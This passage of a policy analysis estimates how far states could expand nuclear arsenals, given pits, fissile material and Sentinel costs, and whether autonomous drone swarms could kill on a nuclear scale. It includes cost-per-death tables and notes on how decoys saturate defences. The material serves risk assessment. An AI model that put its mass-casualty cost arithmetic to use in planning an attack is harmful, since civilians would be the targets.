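A war with hundreds of thousands of warheads could happen only after somebody had built them. A usable nuclear weapon needs fissile material (plutonium or highly enriched uranium), assembly into a warhead, a missile or aircraft to carry it, and a base with a command system that can order its launch. Suppose a state has material for F weapons, W assembled warheads, room for D warheads on its missiles and aircraft, and bases that can support B. The number it can use is then

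N = min(F, W, D, B).

Spending on anything except the scarcest item adds no usable weapons. Each item also starts from whatever earlier production left behind, so after t years a state has

stock + yearly output × t.

The United States and Russia have large stocks left from the Cold War. The United States, at least, now makes very few new warhead parts, so its current output is a poor guide to how fast it could expand its arsenal.

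### Material, cores, missiles and silos

The supply of fissile material does not currently limit how many warheads the United States can build. It built more than 70,000 during the Cold War, according to *Pitting Nuclear Modernization Against Powering AI*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS. The country has since cut its arsenal by 90 percent and kept a large stock of plutonium from the dismantled weapons. A 2000 agreement committed Washington and Moscow to shrinking their plutonium stocks, but it was already nearly defunct when Russia withdrew in October 2025.

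New plutonium cores, or pits, are much harder to obtain. The American stockpile grew from about 300 weapons in 1950 to more than 18,000 in 1960, and the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado mass-produced pits until it closed in 1989. Liang (2026), in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*, reports that Los Alamos National Laboratory then made 31 between 2007 and 2011. In 2019 Congress told the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that builds American warheads, to develop the capacity to make 80 a year. The agency plans to make 30 at Los Alamos and 50 at a new plant at Savannah River, South Carolina. At 80 a year, making a new pit for every warhead in today's stockpile of 3,700 would take 46 years.

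Current output is secret, and public accounts conflict. The law required at least 10 cores in fiscal year 2024 and 20 in 2025. The Los Alamos Study Group, a watchdog, counted one core fit for the stockpile between October 2023 and October 2025, according to the Washington Times (2025). *Director says LANL exceeds pit production objectives* (Salem, 2026) quotes the laboratory's director as saying in January that it had "exceeded all" its objectives. Both accounts could be true if the laboratory's objectives were lower than the law's requirements. A February memo described in *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount* (Liang, 2026) sets a goal of 60 cores a year by the end of 2028. NNSA head Brandon Williams has since said that production is running ahead of what people thought possible, according to an article the Los Alamos Study Group posted.

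The new plants are expensive and slow to build. The NNSA's working estimate for the Savannah River plant is $25 billion, with completion between late 2031 and mid-2035. Williams told senators in May that the timeline and budget were "not acceptable" (Liang, *NNSA Holds Pit Production Hearings*, 2026). If the plant made 50 cores a year for 50 years, construction alone would add $10 million to the cost of each. Warheads need other materials too, and two plants for those materials in Tennessee are each about six years late. The uranium plant will cost $7.45 billion, up from $4.73 billion, and the lithium plant beside it will cost $6 billion, up from at most $1.5 billion. GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the combined delay on the NNSA's major ongoing projects rose from 9 years in 2023 to 30 years in 2025.

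The shortage of new cores is partly a choice. Spaulding points out in *Plutonium Pit Production* (2025) that the United States has thousands of surplus cores in reserve, and he considers new ones technically unnecessary. His employer, the Union of Concerned Scientists, argues in *New Explosive Cores for Nuclear Weapons Unnecessary, Scientists Say* (2025) that some of the old cores could be reused in weapons. JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, concluded this year that cores are ageing slowly and that the changes do not cast doubt on how they perform now. It still recommended building up production in case problems appear later. The lack of new cores therefore delays new types of warhead much more than it would delay a return to somewhat larger numbers of old ones.

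Missiles and their bases are the most expensive part. The United States is replacing its Minuteman III missiles with Sentinel, whose estimated cost rose by 81 percent to about $141 billion. Breaking Defense (2025) reports that officials blamed most of the overrun on the ground works. GAO says the Air Force must replace all of the old system's more than 600 facilities, including 450 silos. The $141 billion total comes to about $313 million per silo, without a warhead. This figure includes design work and command bunkers, so an additional silo would cost less. The Air Force expects the first missiles to enter service in the early 2030s, and Defense One's *Cost estimate for new Sentinel ICBM plan won’t arrive until year’s end* (2026) reports that officials promised a new price by the end of 2026.

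The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states together spent $119 billion on nuclear weapons in 2025, 19 percent more than the year before. Reuters' *World’s nine nuclear-armed states hike spending on nukes by 19%* (2026) gives the largest budgets. The last column divides those budgets by SIPRI's stockpile figures.

| State | Spending in 2025 ($ billion) | Military stockpile | Spending per warhead ($ million) |
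|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 69.2 | 3,700 | 19 |
| China | 13.5 | 620 | 22 |
| United Kingdom | 12.6 | 225 | 56 |
| Russia | 9.5 | 4,400 | 2 |

Britain spends about 25 times as much per warhead as Russia. Part of the gap comes from exchange rates, since a dollar buys more labour in Russia, but fixed costs matter too. Britain has to pay for submarines, a dockyard and a warhead laboratory whether it owns 225 warheads or 1,000. The average cost per warhead is therefore a bad guide to what the next hundred would cost.

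What limits a state's arsenal depends on how many weapons it wants. To deploy more of the 3,700 warheads it already has, the United States needs room on missiles and aircraft. To add thousands more, it could refurbish retired warheads and reuse old cores, but it would also need more launchers. Beyond that, growth would depend on how fast it could produce new cores, and fissile material would become the limit at several tens of thousands of warheads. For a country like North Korea, fissile material is probably the first limit.

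### Shulman's estimate

The most striking estimate of what states could afford is in Shulman (2020), *Comment on "Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction"*, a few lines posted in an online discussion, which Aird and Aldred quote. Carl Shulman suggested that the United States and China could each produce more than 20,000 intercontinental missiles, and that warheads could reach the millions "over a decade or so". He used these inputs:

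- American military spending was over $700 billion a year, about one-thirtieth of GDP.
- At the height of the Cold War the share was about one-tenth.
- Half of the military budget would go to nuclear weapons.
- An additional weapon costs about $20 million, and an intercontinental missile $50 million to $100 million "all-in". He based both on a Brookings study of past American spending.
- Each missile would carry several warheads.

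The first input implies a GDP of about $21 trillion. One-tenth of that is $2.1 trillion, and half of that is $1.05 trillion a year. That buys 21,000 missiles a year at $50 million each, so his "20,000+" must be a yearly figure at the lowest price. The table varies the budget and the price.

| Yearly nuclear budget | Missiles a year at $50 million | At $100 million | At $313 million (Sentinel, per silo) |
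|---|---|---|---|
| $1,050 billion (half of a 1950s-sized military budget) | 21,000 | 10,500 | 3,350 |
| $350 billion (half of the 2020 military budget) | 7,000 | 3,500 | 1,120 |
| $70 billion (about what the US spent on nuclear weapons in 2025) | 1,400 | 700 | 220 |

The bottom row shows that these calculations are a poor guide to the near future. At Shulman's lowest price, the current American nuclear budget would pay for 1,400 new missiles a year, but it actually goes to submarines, bombers, laboratories and crews, and to replacing 450 silos over many years.

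The number of warheads depends on whether the "all-in" price of a missile includes them. If it includes five, a state building 21,000 missiles a year would have about a million warheads after ten years, and two such states would have about two million. If warheads cost a further $20 million each, a missile with five costs $150 million, and the same budget buys 35,000 warheads a year, or 350,000 in a decade. At the Sentinel price, with warheads still at $20 million each, the ten-year total falls to about 127,000. China's totals should be lower still unless it builds more cheaply, because its economy in 2020 was about 70 percent of the size of the American one at market exchange rates.

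Shulman expected mass production and better technology to make warheads cheaper. In the discussion below *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, the post's author replied that the opposite may have happened, since many weapons have become more expensive over the decades and the nuclear industry has shrunk. Recent US experience supports this reply. The Union of Concerned Scientists expects the government to spend $38 billion on "hundreds" of cores. Even if that bought 900, each would cost about $42 million, twice Shulman's figure for a whole weapon. But that price includes restarting an industry on a small scale, while Shulman was imagining production on a very large scale.

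In the 1950s, when the military did take about a tenth of GDP, the United States added roughly 18,000 nuclear weapons in ten years. Its economy is now seven or eight times as large, so the same share of GDP at the same productivity would produce about 140,000 in a decade. This figure, reached separately, is close to the estimate based on Sentinel prices and far below a million.

Fissile material is a harder limit than money. Governments had enough for 70,300 warheads at the Cold War peak, but have since turned some of it into reactor fuel. A million warheads would take 14 times as much. Today the world has very roughly 550 tonnes of separated plutonium, most of it civilian, and 1,200 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium as enough for one bomb. By that measure, these stocks would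 supply a little under 120,000 weapons. Even the lowest ten-year total above would use up the world's entire supply, and millions of warheads would require new reactors and enrichment plants on a scale nobody has attempted.

A frightened government could build such plants faster than the NNSA builds now. The Manhattan Project started its first large plutonium reactor within about two years of beginning work on the site. Shulman is right that two rich states could pay for far larger arsenals than those of the Cold War, but his comment doesn't account for producing the material. With present industry, I expect a determined ten-year race would end in the low hundreds of thousands of weapons at most. He added that AI and robotics might raise the numbers by orders of magnitude, which would change the industrial limits as well as the budget.

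### Why states have built fewer than they could

Aird and Aldred raise the main objection to forecasts of this kind. At least some nuclear-armed states could already make many more warheads, given time to expand their factories, but do not seem to want them. Cheaper production might therefore change little.

The United States is the best example of restraint. Its stockpile has fallen by 88 percent since 1967, while its economy has more than quadrupled. More accurate missiles let it cover the same targets with fewer warheads, treaties with Moscow capped both sides' forces, and successive governments preferred to spend the money elsewhere. In his first term, President Trump reportedly asked for a far larger arsenal. The Federation of American Scientists' *‘Small Hands’ Don’t Like Small Nuclear Arsenals* recounts that his advisers explained why this was not feasible, and adds that the military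 thought it already had too many warheads. Russia's decline from about 40,000 warheads is weaker evidence of restraint, because the Soviet Union had spent a larger share of its income on arms than the United States had, and after 1991 Russia could not have afforded to keep such an arsenal.

Some states may already be building nuclear weapons about as fast as they reasonably can. Aird and Aldred name North Korea, Pakistan and perhaps India. Cheaper production would probably enlarge these states' arsenals, with serious consequences for their neighbours, but it would not by itself produce enormous numbers of weapons. If all three multiplied their stockpiles by ten, they would have about 4,200 warheads between them, slightly fewer than Russia has now.

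More worryingly, restraint may depend on what rivals do. Williams told Salem (2026), in *Williams seeks to shake up NNSA's 'business as usual'*, that the United States "slept for almost 30 years" after the Cold War, hoping that others would slow down too, and that China in particular did the opposite. Founders Pledge's *Is this a new nuclear arms race?* reports that in 2023 a commission set up by Congress urged the country to prepare to deploy more warheads and expand its capacity to make them. ExchangeMonitor's *U.S., other powers increased spending on nuclear weapons in 2025* (2026) reports that the American nuclear budget grew by about $12.4 billion in 2025, nearly as much as China's whole nuclear budget. Even so, the United States spends only about 0.2 percent of its GDP on nuclear weapons, compared with the 5 percent assumed in Shulman's scenario.

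A state's preference for a small force can change quickly. China kept a much smaller force than it could afford for decades, but it has added an average of 28 warheads a year since 2013. To match the American stockpile within a decade, it would have to add about 310 a year, eleven times as many. Plutonium is a likelier constraint on that buildup than money or silos. The cost, $13.5 billion, is less than a tenth of one percent of China's GDP, and satellite images in 2021 revealed that it was building about 300 silos in its northern deserts. But China is thought to have stopped making plutonium for weapons around 1990, which is why foreign analysts watch its new civilian breeder reactors so closely.

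### Breakout from storage

Breakout is a build-up fast enough that rivals cannot respond before it changes the balance. A state with warheads in storage and empty places on its missiles can attempt one without making new warheads. The United States keeps one warhead on each of about 400 Minuteman missiles, which can carry three, so filling the empty places would add about 800 deployed warheads. Making 800 new warhead cores at 80 a year would take ten years, while loading existing warheads would take months to a few years, depending on the missile and the number of trained crews.

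A state can use stored warheads to replace a faulty type or answer a rival's build-up, but rivals see them as a threat. Suppose two states each have 1,000 warheads in storage, and a third has none and can build 100 a year. If one of the first two deploys its whole reserve, the other can match it at about the same speed, but the third needs ten years. Large reserves therefore reduce the danger of breakout between the states that hold them, but give other states a reason to build early. China is in roughly the third state's position because America and Russia both hold large reserves, although many of Russia's stored warheads are for short-range weapons and could not go onto missiles aimed at America.

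New START limited this kind of breakout by capping each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, with each bomber counted as one, and by allowing inspections. It did not limit warheads in storage. When the treaty expired in February, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. That period ended in August without a new agreement. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that Moscow had offered to keep the limits, that Washington wanted a better deal that included China, and that the two sides were not in talks.

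Both sides' complaints involve stored warheads and China. In July Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, said that New START had lapsed because Washington was ready to use what Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, called its "breakaway nuclear capability" (*New START Treaty Not Extended*, 2026). He probably meant the American ability to put stored warheads back on missiles, which Russia also has. In September the Kremlin's spokesman said that arms control talks should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026).

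On 19 November Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable and did not commit to cutting their arsenals (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). In his own remarks, Xi called for the complete elimination of nuclear weapons, although Meduza's *Xi Jinping calls for total elimination of nuclear weapons* (2026) notes that China is expanding its arsenal aggressively.

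China has long refused formal arms control talks, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia. This difference makes a three-way limit hard to design. A freeze at present levels would leave China with about a sixth of the American stockpile, while an equal ceiling at the American level would let China expand its arsenal about sixfold.

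## Whether a very large drone fleet could kill on the scale of nuclear weapons

Small attack drones need nothing as scarce as plutonium, so a state can build them by the million. Some researchers argue that a fleet of that size would be a weapon of mass destruction if it could fly without pilots. Their argument has five premises:

1. Autonomy removes the need for one pilot per drone, so a few people could launch any number.
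2. Each drone is cheap.
3. The number of people a fleet can kill grows with the number of drones.
4. Defences can protect particular places but not a whole population.
5. Some state or armed group would build such a fleet and use it against civilians.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, borrows the idea of scalability from computing, where a thousand times as much hardware can do a thousand times as much work. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), he argues that "when you have scalable death, you have a weapon of mass destruction". Kallenborn, a weapons analyst, wrote for the Modern War Institute at West Point that armed, fully autonomous swarms could exceed any casualty threshold and could not reliably tell soldiers from civilians. The physicist Anthony Aguirre added cost estimates to the argument. In July 2026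 Choussat restated it, paying more attention to the limits of defences and to who might want such a weapon.

Whether drones could match nuclear weapons depends on what they are compared with. The Hiroshima bomb killed at least 140,000 people. Maas and colleagues set their threshold for a global catastrophe at a million deaths, and the largest war in the Rutgers famine study would kill 360 million people directly. Kallenborn, whom Maas and colleagues quote, thinks swarms could do as much harm as the bombs at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but probably not as much as most major nuclear weapons.

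### Testing the cost estimates

Aguirre's estimate, as Maas and colleagues report it, starts with a drone that costs $100. He assumes that half the drones kill one person each, and doubles the cost to pay for delivery. In general,

cost = K × c × d / s,

where K is the number of deaths, c the price of a drone, d the multiplier for delivery and s the share of drones that kill someone. His inputs give $400 per death, or $40 million for 100,000 deaths. The table varies the price and the success rate, and keeps his doubling for delivery.

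| For 100,000 deaths | 50% success | 10% success | 1% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones needed | 200,000 | 1 million | 10 million |
| Cost at $100 each | $40 million | $200 million | $2 billion |
| Cost at $500 each | $200 million | $1 billion | $10 billion |
| Cost at $1,000 each | $400 million | $2 billion | $20 billion |

Many governments could afford most of these sums, so cost alone would not rule out an attack on the scale of Hiroshima. A low success rate also requires many more drones, which take longer to build and are harder to hide. A government might conceal 200,000 drones, but ten million is about as many as Ukraine now makes in a year.

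Maas and colleagues object that states already have other ways to kill on this scale. They cite an estimate of $48.5 million for a Minuteman III missile with three warheads, or about $16 million per warhead. If each warhead killed 82,000 people, the average in the largest Rutgers war, the cost would be about $200 per death, half of Aguirre's figure for drones. His figure rises to $2,000 if the drones have a 10 percent success rate. But new missiles cost far more. At Sentinel's $313 million per silo, with one warhead on each missile, a nuclear attack would cost about $3,800 per death.

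Neither weapon is clearly cheaper, and the cost comparison matters only to states that could acquire either. Maas and colleagues concede that drones might appeal to a country that cannot get fissile material, because drones depend less on internationally controlled supplies.

Turchin's 2018 paper, *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, estimated the cost of killing everyone with drones. One $30 drone for each of ten billion people, more than were alive, would cost $300 billion, assuming that every drone killed someone and delivery was free. Turchin thought even this was too much for a superpower. With Aguirre's assumptions about success and delivery, the total is $1.2 trillion. At a 10 percent success rate, it is $6 trillion.

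Turchin took $100 billion as the most a superpower would spend on one weapon. Under his own assumptions, each drone could cost at most $10 to fit that budget. If 10 percent of the drones succeeded and delivery doubled the cost of each one, the limit would fall to 50 cents per drone.

### Output and the price of a drone

Maas and colleagues based their doubts about supply on figures from before mass production. The defence publisher Janes estimated in 2019 that the world would buy about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade. Consumers bought around five million drones in 2020, and forecasters expected sales of 9.6 million in 2030.

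Since then Ukraine and Russia have built millions of small first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera. *Winning*, from the military news site StrategyPage, puts Ukraine's output of all drones at 1.5 million in 2024 and about five million in 2025. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, counts only FPVs and puts 2025 output at about three million for Ukraine and two million for Russia.

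Output has kept growing in 2026. In January the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) put the country's capacity at more than eight million FPVs a year. By July President Zelensky was claiming ten million drones of all kinds a year, with a target of 20 million if foreign partners helped, according to Struck-Feshchenko (2026), in *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*. In November Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, estimated that Ukraine would make eight to nine million FPVs in 2026. RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* reports his estimate and a Ukrainian intelligence figure of 7.3 million for Russia's plans. Ukraine's general staff says that Russia plans about three million more than in 2025, which implies over four million Russian FPVs that year, twice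 the American group's count.

The figures disagree partly because some cover only FPVs and others describe capacity or plans rather than output. Many also come from a government at war. But even the lowest count, two million in one year, is a thousand times what Janes expected in a decade. Janes was probably thinking of larger aircraft, which is a reason not to treat its estimate as a limit on small ones. Supply problems have hampered production but not stopped it. StrategyPage reports that Chinese component makers struggled to keep up and that China stopped supplying Ukraine in 2025, but that Ukraine quickly found other suppliers.

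If one drone in ten killed someone, killing a million people would take ten million drones, about a year of Ukrainian production. The supply objection therefore no longer holds at Maas and colleagues' threshold. It does still hold at the scale of a large nuclear war, because killing 360 million people at the same success rate would take 3.6 billion drones, or about 360 years of production.

Turchin expected mass production to make drones much cheaper. He used an engineering cost calculator that gives a sevenfold fall in unit cost when production rises a thousandfold. If this means cumulative production, it implies a learning rate, the percentage by which unit cost falls with each doubling. A thousandfold increase is 9.97 doublings, so the learning rate r satisfies

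(1 − r)^9.97 = 1/7,

which gives r ≈ 0.18, or 18 percent. A $10 drone would then cost about $1.40 after a thousandfold increase. Turchin thought that increase was close, partly because he relied on a forecast that consumers would buy 67 million drones in 2021. Actual sales in 2020, by Maas and colleagues' figure, were less than a tenth of that.

The same learning rate gives a much less dramatic result for the drones that armies use. Cutting the price of an FPV from $500 to Aguirre's $100 would take a 300-fold increase in cumulative production. Ukraine and Russia have made roughly 25 million drones since the start of 2024, so the price would reach $100 after seven or eight billion. A learning rate of 30 percent would require only a 23-fold increase, while 10 percent would require a 40,000-fold increase. The price forecast is not very reliable because it depends so heavily on the learning rate,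 which is uncertain.

Production experience also lowers the cost of a fixed design, but drone designs keep changing during war. Choussat puts the cost of an add-on that lets an FPV drone finish its attack after losing contact with its pilot at about $500, which doubles the cost of the drone. He expects a system that can search for people on its own to cost thousands of dollars at first. A smaller, simpler drone could reach $100 sooner, since toy drones already cost less than that, but it would differ from the drones that have proved effective in Ukraine.

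### How many drones reach a target

Few results from Ukraine come near Aguirre's 50 percent success rate. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced 819,737 video-confirmed strikes by FPV and bomber drones in 2025, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores*. Nearly a third of them hit soldiers, DroneXL (2026) reports. Dividing these numbers by the three to five million drones Ukraine built that year gives only a rough success rate, because some drones were still in storage at the end of the year, bombers can fly again, and a hit does not always kill.

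Long-range drones hit their targets less often. RBC-Ukraine's *More effective than Shaheds* (2026) quotes unnamed sources who put the hit rate at 10 to 12 percent for Ukraine's long-range drones and 3 to 5 percent for Russia's Shaheds. According to Euromaidan Press' *Only 10% of Ukraine’s deep strikes hit their targets* (2025), the British defence institute RUSI found that Ukraine has to send 100 to 150 drones, at up to $80,000 each, for ten to get through to well-defended Russian sites. At the top price, Ukraine spends $800,000 to $1.2 million for each drone that gets through.

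| Drones | What the rate measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian FPV and bomber drones, 2025 | Confirmed hits per drone built | 16–27% |
| Ukrainian FPV and bomber drones, 2025 | Confirmed hits on soldiers per drone built | 5–9% |
| Ukrainian long-range drones, 2026 | Drones that hit their targets | 10–12% |
| Ukrainian long-range drones against well-defended sites | Drones that get through | 7–10% |
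| Russian Shaheds, 2026 | Drones that hit their targets | 3–5% |

Success rates can change within months. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* cites Ukrainian military data showing that nearly 70 percent of strikes with GMLRS, an American guided rocket, succeeded in 2022, around 30 percent in 2023 and 2024, and often only about 8 percent in 2025. Aviation Week's *Fire Point Sees Signs FP-1 Success Rate Improving* describes a similar "long and steep decline", followed by signs of recovery, for a Ukrainian long-range drone that had surprised Russian defences in late 2024. The Financial Times found that Russian drones were getting through at three times their earlier rate after a change of tactics, according to Euromaidan Press' *FT*. A state that stored a large fleet for years could not know what success rate to expect when it finally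 used the fleet.

People were arguing about defences well before this evidence existed. In 2017 Russell and the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of tiny autonomous drones hunt down politicians and activists. Paul Scharre, who had led the Pentagon working group on autonomy in weapons, replied in *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (CNAS, 2017) that every military technology has a countermeasure, and that something as simple as chicken wire could defeat the drones in the film. In *Why You Should Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2018), Russell, Aguirre and two colleagues cited the German bombing of British cities in 1940 and 1941. They wrote that British countermeasures were no more than 1.5 percent effective after 40,000 bomber sorties, even though Britain had every reason to improve them.

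So far the evidence from long-range attacks favours Scharre. Around nine in ten of these drones fail, a far higher failure rate than in the Blitz. But his example of chicken wire makes defence sound easier than it is. RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’* describes how Russian troops have nets, extra armour, short-range jammers and training in how to fight drones. Ukrainian drones still hit soldiers hundreds of thousands of times in a year.

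Civilians have hardly any of this protection, so a surprise attack on them might succeed more often than attacks on soldiers do. But skilled pilots chose and pursued most of the targets in Fedorov's count, and software would probably do worse. People can also go indoors. These uncertain factors have opposite effects, so 10 percent is a more reasonable working figure than 50, but it could easily be several times too high or too low.

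### Pilots and range

Human pilots could carry out a very large number of attacks without autonomy. If each pilot flew ten drones a day, about 2,700 pilots could fly ten million in a year. Autonomy matters when an attacker wants to fly many drones at once, before people can take shelter, or has few people willing to take part. Flying a million drones at once would take a million pilots or software that can replace them.

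Armies do not yet use such software anywhere near that scale, and the swarms reported in Ukraine have had at most eight drones. To show how fast the numbers can grow, Kallenborn pointed out that the chipmaker Intel flew 100 drones at once in 2016 and 2,018 in 2018. But flying in formation is much easier than finding people who are trying to hide. Maas and colleagues mention a United Nations report suggesting that a Turkish-made drone attacked retreating soldiers in Libya without human control. They also mention that Israel used swarms in Gaza in 2021 to find and strike targets.

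Forecasts of autonomous killing have sometimes been premature. Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?* describes a forecasting question on whether an autonomous assassination would happen by 2025, which resolved "no". It also notes that the United States has since set up an Autonomous Warfare Command.

Choussat thinks the slow spread of autonomy in Ukraine is misleading. Armies keep pilots because a drone on a battlefield has to tell enemies from friends, see through camouflage and choose a vehicle's weak points. An attacker who did not care whom it killed would not need most of these abilities. Kallenborn agrees that reliable discrimination between targets may require near-human intelligence, and treats the lack of such discrimination as part of what makes swarms weapons of mass destruction. This is a good argument that mass killing does not require software as capable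 as a pilot, but nobody has demonstrated that simpler software would work well in a real city.

Range is a more serious problem for the argument. Turchin estimated that a small battery-powered drone could travel only one or two kilometres, and even the fibre-optic FPVs in Ukraine can reach only about 40. Drones that can reach another country's cities are far more expensive. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Plans to Launch 1,000 Long-Range Drones Per Day Against Russia* (2026) puts Ukraine's output of these at about 300 a day, or some 110,000 a year, roughly 1 percent of all the drones the country makes. Each costs $80,000, as much as 160 FPVs.

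Maas and colleagues describe a related trade-off. Very small drones might be cheap enough to build by the billion, but limits on power, range and payload would probably make them useful for little more than reconnaissance. Drones that can kill at a useful distance are larger and harder to make in such numbers. A larger drone could kill more than one person, but Maas and colleagues argue that the bottleneck would then be the supply of munitions instead of the supply of drones.

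Proponents expect attackers to transport short-range drones most of the way, so the limited range would add to the cost of an attack rather than prevent it. Aguirre allows $100 per drone for transport, but no such operation has ever taken place to test that figure. If delivery multiplied the total cost by ten instead of two, his $40 million estimate would rise to $200 million, or $1 billion at a 10 percent success rate. Weight is also a problem, since Turchin calculates that a billion drones of 100 grams each would weigh 100,000 tonnes.

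An attacker would also have to reach several regions to cause a global catastrophe as Maas and colleagues define it. After the first attack, governments elsewhere would close borders, search cargo and tell people to stay inside. An attacker with ten million drones in one country's warehouses would therefore find it much harder to kill a million people across several continents than the drones' success rate alone suggests.

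### Who would build and use such a fleet

Scharre also doubted the film's political assumptions, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes him listing: governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction, no effective defence exists, governments cannot keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and terrorists can launch large coordinated attacks. He called these "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful". The first has since partly come true, as governments have produced small lethal drones in enormous numbers, though to fight soldiers rather than exterminate civilians.

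His doubts about terrorists have held up better. Russell, Aguirre and colleagues argued that autonomous drones could become cheaper than AK-47 rifles, and that the Islamic State's 2015 budget of about $2 billion would probably have bought millions of them on a black market. But the group had to spend that money on fighting a war and governing its territory, and it would also have needed places to store the drones and people to maintain them. Maas and colleagues think an armed group would struggle to prepare an attack of that size unnoticed.

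In January 2018, attackers sent home-made drones against a Russian air base in Syria. Reports of how many drones they used range from ten in Kallenborn's article to 31 in Turchin's. In *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre (2018) expected similar attacks with more drones and greater autonomy, but not on a scale that would justify the term "weapons of mass destruction".

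A state is more likely to build such a fleet. Choussat thinks the great powers would gain little from indiscriminate swarms, since they already have nuclear weapons and their armies need drones that can discriminate between targets. Weaker states might want them as a deterrent. In his view, a swarm could threaten a city more reliably than chemical weapons and, unlike a disease, would not spread back to the country that used it. That motive is plausible, but a deterrent has to frighten an enemy who can prepare for it. If the drones could not cross the sea, or if a rival's defences might cut their success rate from 10 percent to 1 percent, they would be a much less dependable deterrent than a few nuclear missiles.

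Kallenborn cites the firebombing of Dresden, Syria's use of chemical weapons and several genocides in Africa as evidence that some governments are willing to kill civilians in large numbers. The war in Ukraine adds a more direct example. The Institute for the Study of War describes Russian FPV strikes on clearly civilian targets as so frequent that the practice is known as a "human safari". Pilots can see their victims through the camera, so the strikes are deliberate rather than software errors. They are strong evidence that an army will use drones on civilians, even without autonomy.

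Maas and colleagues single out genocide and mass repression as cases that need more research. Most of the objections are weaker in these cases because a government attacking people on its own territory does not have to send drones abroad or get past another state's air defences. It does not need expensive weapons either. In Rwanda in 1994, killers armed mostly with machetes, clubs and guns murdered more than half a million people in about a hundred days. Governments planning such crimes have always had to find a great many participants. Russell's point about scalability matters most here, since software could replace people who might refuse. The deaths could be many times those at Hiroshima, but if they all occurred in one country, they would not meet Maas and colleagues' definition of a global catastrophe.

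### Turchin's conditions for a global catastrophe

Instead of dismissing the objections, Turchin turned each one into a condition that would have to hold before drone swarms could threaten the whole world:

- A basic drone costs less than $10, and perhaps less than $1.
- Drones can travel more than 1,000 kilometres, possibly with help from larger ones.
- They can get past defences, and they outnumber the people under protection.
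- Superintelligent AI arrives at least several years after cheap drones can guide themselves. Otherwise it would be the greater danger.
- An arms race, a world war, a cyberattack or a faulty command leads to their use against large civilian populations.

Few of these conditions hold in 2026. The standard attack drone costs 50 times the upper price limit, drones with the necessary range cost thousands of times as much, and defences stop most of them. General AI has advanced quickly since 2018, so a long delay before superintelligence now looks less likely. Only the arms race is clearly under way. Ukraine and Russia together are making fewer than 20 million small military drones this year, whereas Turchin thought factories might be able to produce tens of billions in the 2020s.

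Turchin put the chance that drone swarms cause human extinction at about 1 percent, without deriving the number. Five independent conditions with a 40 percent chance each would give the same result, but these conditions are not independent, because a severe arms race would bring more money for production, longer range and better ways around defences, so several of them could be met together. The estimate is best read as a judgement that extinction is unlikely but the risk deserves attention.

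He thinks drones are much more likely to add to the harm of a world war in which states also use nuclear and biological weapons. If cheap drones ever gained enough range and endurance, they could reach people the other weapons had missed, which would matter for human survival. Today's drones would add little. If a nuclear war killed 360 million people directly, a drone attack that killed another million would raise the total by less than 0.3 percent. Drones could have a much larger effect on expected deaths by changing how likely such a war is to begin.

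## How large drone fleets change the military balance between states

A defence can fire only so many shots in the time it takes a group of drones to arrive. Up to that limit, sending more drones achieves little, but beyond it nearly every extra drone reaches its target. Suppose an air base can fire S shots, each with a chance p of destroying a drone. If A drones attack, and that is more than the defence can destroy, the number that get through is

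A − p × S.

The table assumes that 80 percent of shots succeed.

| Attacking drones | Shots | Drones destroyed | Drones that get through | Share that get through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 120 | 96 | 4 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 120 | 96 | 904 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 1,200 | 960 | 40 | 4% |

A defender with 120 shots can stop 96 drones before running out, so 4 drones from an attack of 100 get through. If both sides grow tenfold, the share that gets through stays at 4 percent, but the number rises to 40. An air base with 40 parked aircraft might lose four to the smaller attack and all 40 to the larger one. If the defender also had ten times as many bases, and the attacker spread its drones evenly over them, only four would reach each base.

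These figures overstate how well the defence would do unless it can see the result of each shot before firing again. If it had to fire all 120 shots at once at 100 drones, it could aim two shots at each of 20 drones and one at each of the other 80, and about 17 drones would get through. If the attacker added 900 unarmed decoys that the defence could not tell from the 100 armed drones, about 90 of the armed drones would get through.

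Wayne Hughes, a US Navy captain and researcher, applied the same subtraction to ships that fire missiles at each other. In a simple version of his salvo equations,

ships lost = (m × A − d × B) / h,

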